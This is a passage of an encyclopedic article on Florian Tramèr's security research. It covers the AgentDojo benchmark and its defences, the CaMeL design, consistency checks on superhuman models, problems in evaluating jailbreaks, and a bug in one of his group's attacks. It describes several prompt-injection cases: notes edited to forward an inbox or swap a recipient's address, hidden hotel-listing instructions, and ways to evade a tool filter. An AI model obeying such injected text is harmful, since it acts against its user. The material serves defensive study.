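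Debenedetti and colleagues then added four defences to GPT-4o. Putting markers around all outside text and telling the model to ignore instructions between them slightly improved its performance on ordinary tasks. A separate classifier trained to spot injections raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. Repeating the user's request after every tool call worked fairly well, but they doubted it would stop an attacker who knew about it, since the injected text could include an instruction to ignore any later ones.

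In the most effective defence, which was also very simple, the agent picks the tools it will need before reading any outside data and gives up the rest. An agent asked to summarise some emails, for example, keeps only the tool for reading them, so it cannot follow an injected instruction to send one. This reduced the attacker's success rate to 7.5%.

That figure needs some caution. Many of the tests pair a task that only reads data with an attack that has to change or send something, which is the case the filter handles best. In 17% of the tests, the tools for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. If the user gives the agent several jobs in one session, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait for a job that comes with the right tools. Nobody had designed the attack with the filter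 in mind. A 7.5% success rate is also high when an attacker can send as many emails as they like.

Debenedetti and colleagues expected their attacks to become outdated quickly, so they made it easy to add new attacks, tasks and defences to the benchmark. This design follows from the 2020 study of thirteen defences, which had shown that testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks proves little. A full run of the security tests on GPT-4o cost about $35. In May 2025 the benchmark won first prize in SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety. Researchers were still using it in 2026, when it offered over 900 pairings of task and attack, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

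### CaMeL

The tool filter works because the agent makes a decision before reading anything an attacker could have written. CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and Tramèr developed with researchers at Google, applies the same principle to the whole task. They released the paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, in 2025 and presented it in April 2026 at SaTML, the IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The programmer Simon Willison had proposed part of the idea in 2023, when he suggested splitting an assistant into two models, only one of which would see untrusted text.

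Suppose a user asks an agent to email the budget to whoever requested it in Tuesday's meeting. The address is in the meeting notes, which other people can edit.

1. The first model sees the user's request and nothing else. From that it writes a complete plan: open Tuesday's notes, find the address of the person who asked for the budget, fetch the budget, send it to that address.
2. A second model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools. If someone has added a line telling it to forward the whole inbox, it has no means of doing so, and it can't add a step to the plan.
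3. The system stores the address together with a record of where it came from, in this case the notes. The budget carries a similar record.
4. Before the email goes out, the system checks these records against a rule. The rule might allow a document to go to people who already have access to it, and require the user's approval for anyone else.

The last two steps are there because a fixed plan isn't enough. An attacker who can edit the notes could replace the requester's address with their own. The second model would return that address, and the agent would carry out the user's plan with the wrong recipient. The check can catch this because it depends on where the address came from and who may see the budget, and the text in the notes doesn't change either of those, however persuasive it is.

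CaMeL is built on the assumption that the second model will sometimes be fooled, and it limits what can happen when that occurs. A classifier that looks for suspicious wording has to recognise each new attack, an approach that Tramèr had spent years showing tends to fail badly.

This kind of isolation doesn't stop every attack. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues gave the example of a user who asks for a hotel recommendation when one of the listings contains hidden instructions to choose that hotel. The agent follows its plan and takes no forbidden action, but the user gets the answer the attacker wanted. Tracking the origin of the recommendation doesn't help much, since it would come from the listings anyway.

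Planning in advance also works poorly for requests such as "do whatever Anna's email asks", which give the first model almost nothing to plan from because the instructions are in the text it isn't allowed to read. The protection also depends on someone writing sensible rules. Rules that are too loose still let the budget go to the wrong person, while overly strict ones make the user approve so many harmless emails that they may stop reading the requests.

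The group has since turned to agents that browse the web, where nearly everything on the screen is untrusted. The *Publications* list of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, includes a NeurIPS 2026 paper on this, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. Nikolić is the first author, and the co-authors include Rando, Debenedetti and Tramèr.

### Company, funding and present post

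In 2024 Tramèr co-founded Invariant Labs, a Zurich company working on the security of AI agents, and became its academic adviser. Three of his co-authors on AgentDojo, Mislav Balunović, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, worked at both the company and ETH. Snyk, which sells tools for finding security flaws in software, bought Invariant Labs in June 2025.

The Swiss National Science Foundation gave Tramèr a project grant in 2023. He received six more grants in 2024, from Schmidt Sciences, FAR AI, the AI Safety Fund, Open Philanthropy, Lightspeed and the Foresight Institute. Most of this money came from organisations that fund AI safety, and Schmidt Sciences supports him through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. He also received research awards from Amazon and Google that year.

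Several of the group's papers have won awards besides the two ICML prizes of 2024. The unlearning paper won a best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. A paper on checking whether software delivers the differential privacy it is supposed to provide won a distinguished paper award at USENIX Security in 2023. Another, on fooling a classifier while triggering as few of its alarms as possible, was runner-up for best paper at SaTML in 2024. In 2021, before Tramèr started at ETH, a workshop on adversarial machine learning named him a rising star.

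Tramèr is still an assistant professor at ETH. He belongs to its information security centre and is associated with its AI Center. In June 2026 he and his colleagues held the first Real World AI Security conference, a three-day meeting at Stanford for work on AI and security that has had practical effects. He is co-chairing SaTML 2027 with Fabio Pierazzi.

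## Public views on AI risk and on how defences should be tested

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked Tramèr why he cared about AI existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe caused by AI. He answered in a short, undated statement that AI systems can gain new abilities suddenly and go from nearly useless to widely deployed very quickly. This makes it hard to predict what they will soon be able to do, so he thinks researchers should look for ways to identify and reduce such threats before they fully appear.

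He also expected this research to help with present harms, including automated weapons, misinformation and increased inequality. The argument depends only on uncertainty about what is coming, and Tramèr doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is or when one might happen. He takes no position on regulation.

The statement then raises three research questions. One is how to test a system more capable than its testers. A normal test compares a system's answers with the correct ones, which is impossible if no human knows the correct ones. Tramèr expects any AI that threatens humanity to be superhuman in some way, since no single person seems to have ever posed such a threat.

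He also asks how outsiders could audit AI systems for security flaws and misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Public scrutiny has repeatedly exposed severe flaws in ordinary software, but he thinks the most dangerous AI systems will probably come from groups that work out of public view.

Finally, he asks whether AI systems can have security boundaries, so that a system can use some capabilities but not others. A phone, for example, can give an app access to the camera but not the contacts list. He wonders whether one AI system could keep another in check, or whether this would only postpone the problem. CaMeL is an attempt to build a security boundary. In Schmidt Sciences' 2025 impact report, Tramèr says the "particularly scary part" of prompt injection is that the attack sits in "completely static data", such as a shared document.

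Tramèr also co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) and its interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. At a 2023 summit in Britain, thirty countries had agreed to support such a report. The report summarises the state of the research on behalf of a large group, so it is weak evidence of any one contributor's views.

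### Looking for contradictions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Tramèr and two students at ETH Zurich, Fluri and Paleka, proposed testing superhuman systems by searching for answers that contradict each other.

A forecasting model might give Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so at least one forecast must be wrong, and anyone could notice this years before the tournament. In general, the tester looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way and checks whether the model's answers are too. A contradiction proves that the model has made a mistake, but not which answer is wrong.

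Fluri and colleagues tried four such checks on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, using 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast. Some quantities can only move in one direction, so the predicted world record for the men's 100 metres shouldn't get slower over time. The most complex check uses Bayes' rule, which connects four forecasts about two events, A and B:

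P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

Each side is the probability that both events happen. If a model puts P(B) at 50% and P(A given B) at 60%, it implies a 30% chance of both. If it also puts P(A) at 40% and P(B given A) at 50%, it implies a 20% chance of both, which contradicts the first figure.

Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

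| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The Bayes' rule figures look worse than they are because the score for that check is the square root of the gap between the two sides. A gap of just over 4 percentage points is therefore enough for a strong violation, while the probabilities of an event and its opposite have to add up to more than 20 points above or below 100%. Still, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo on this check and much better on the others. Randomness in the models' output didn't explain the results. When the researchers asked the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as with reworded questions.

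Both models were probably worse forecasters than people, so Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect the game, so the rating should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black a 0% chance after that move was played.

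Letting Leela search eight times as far reduced failures, but only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A program that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela contradict itself was better than random sampling at finding the remaining failures, and found up to nine times as many severe ones. This matters for Tramèr's original question because a very capable system may fail so rarely that testers never come across a failure by chance.

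Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question would pass the opposite, rewording and Bayes' rule checks without knowing anything. The follow-up paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), includes a check that the probabilities of A and of B add up to the same total as those of "A and B" and "A or B", and this forecaster would pass that too. Other consistency checks could catch it, but none could catch a forecaster whose beliefs are coherent but false.

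Improving a model's score on one check may not make it more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the opposite check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They warned that passing simple checks is not enough reason to fully trust even a much better model.

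### Why language models are harder to test

Contradictions are easy to recognise, but most failures that people worry about in language models are not, as Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. "Adversarial ML" is the study of machine learning under attack. They published this position paper at ICML in 2026 under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

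For about a decade, much of the field had worked on one artificial problem. The attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and succeeds if the classifier gets the image wrong. Real attackers don't have to respect this limit, so a classifier that resists such changes isn't necessarily secure. But one that can't resist them certainly isn't, and the limit allows researchers to compare defences fairly. Even this problem remains largely unsolved. Jailbreaks lack most of what made it manageable:

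| | Small changes to images | Jailbreaks of language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Each pixel, by at most 8 steps | Any text, and sometimes the model's parameters |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | "Harmful" output, which has no formal definition |
| How to find the strongest attacks | Follow the gradient | Often human trial and error |
| How to score the result | Count the wrong labels | Usually ask another language model |
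| What researchers test | A fixed model they can inspect | Often a private system that changes without notice |

Using another language model to score the results causes its own problems. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. They can also make a defence look better than it is. A defence that filters output in much the same way as the judge will remove nearly everything the judge would have flagged. It then gets an almost perfect score, which leaves out the harmful answers that both miss.

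Rando and colleagues find similar problems in other areas Tramèr has worked on. Proper tests of membership inference, such as LiRA, need many extra models, but training a single large language model can cost millions of dollars. It is also less clear what counts as being in the training data when that data covers much of the internet. A model might describe the plot of a Harry Potter book after training on Wikipedia and reviews, without any training on the book. Unlearning originally meant making a model indistinguishable from one trained without a particular record. Developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as biological weapons, while keeping related knowledge of biology and virology.

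Rando and colleagues discuss several reasonable objections in the paper. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may generally be true, but see very little improvement against the strongest attacks.

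They also agree that companies protect users by combining several safeguards and keeping the details secret, but they worry that outsiders can't test such systems properly. Tramèr raises the same auditing problem in his statement for the Future of Life Institute.

The 2026 title claims more than the argument supports, because if nobody can measure progress reliably, it is hard to show that there has been none. The argument is also weaker for prompt injection, where success is often easy to define. In AgentDojo, for example, it can mean that the agent sent the attacker an email. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that such tests still rely on simulated workplaces and that attackers can use any text they like.

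Their main recommendation is that researchers state whether a paper is meant to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding, and that others judge it by that aim. They accept a vague definition of harm in papers that expose a security problem, if the danger is clear and immediate. They argue that scientific work should concentrate on small problems with exact rules, even artificial ones. For example, they suggest studying jailbreaks that can only add a fixed amount of text before a request. They see little hope of solving the larger problems if researchers can't solve ones like that.

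Later in 2025, Tramèr, Nasr, Carlini and 11 colleagues described in *The Attacker Moves Second* how they used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences for language models. Most of these defences had seemed almost unbreakable in their developers' own tests.

### An error in the group's own attack

Exact rules also make mistakes easier to catch, as Tramèr's group had found a few months before the position paper. In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence for image classifiers in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, feeds them to the network together and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. That November, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr published an attack that reduced the defended model's accuracy to nearly zero.

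Fort couldn't reproduce the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traces the problem to a coding error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each limited to changing a pixel by 8 steps, but the code measured those steps from the previous round's image instead of the original. The changes could therefore add up to 16 steps after two rounds and 160 after twenty. A mid-grey pixel, which should have stayed mid-grey, could turn completely black or white.

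Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024. Two days later Fort made it public on the social network Bluesky, where Tramèr (2024) began his reply, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that." He maintained that the conclusions didn't change drastically. He wrote that the defence still suffered from gradient masking and that its accuracy under attack was at most about 15%.

The corrected paper supports him on both points. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) combined the group's work with a separate evaluation by researchers in Tübingen and Lausanne. They kept to the 8-step limit and attacked a simplified version of the defence that averaged the layers' predictions, because the original way of combining them masked the gradient. The resulting images also fooled the full defence. Its accuracy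 fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, compared with 62% and 48% under a standard set of automated attacks.

They also tested whether the original evaluation of the defence had been strong enough. They retrained the model's last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example within the limit, then ran the original attack. The attack found an adversarial example for only 60% of the images.

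Fort's own preliminary result was more favourable to the defence, with accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that respected the limit. He tested a stronger version of the model than Zhang and colleagues could build from the released code, so the two results don't contradict each other. Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. In a lecture at EPFL, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of labels, and most people made the same mistake as the model, such as taking a house for a road. Zhang and colleagues agreed that some of their altered images resembled the wrong class, but found that others didn't.

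The corrected paper acknowledges Fort for finding the bug and recommends a simple precaution, which the group used for its new attack. One program creates the altered images and saves them to disk, and a separate program then tests them against the original images and the original defence.
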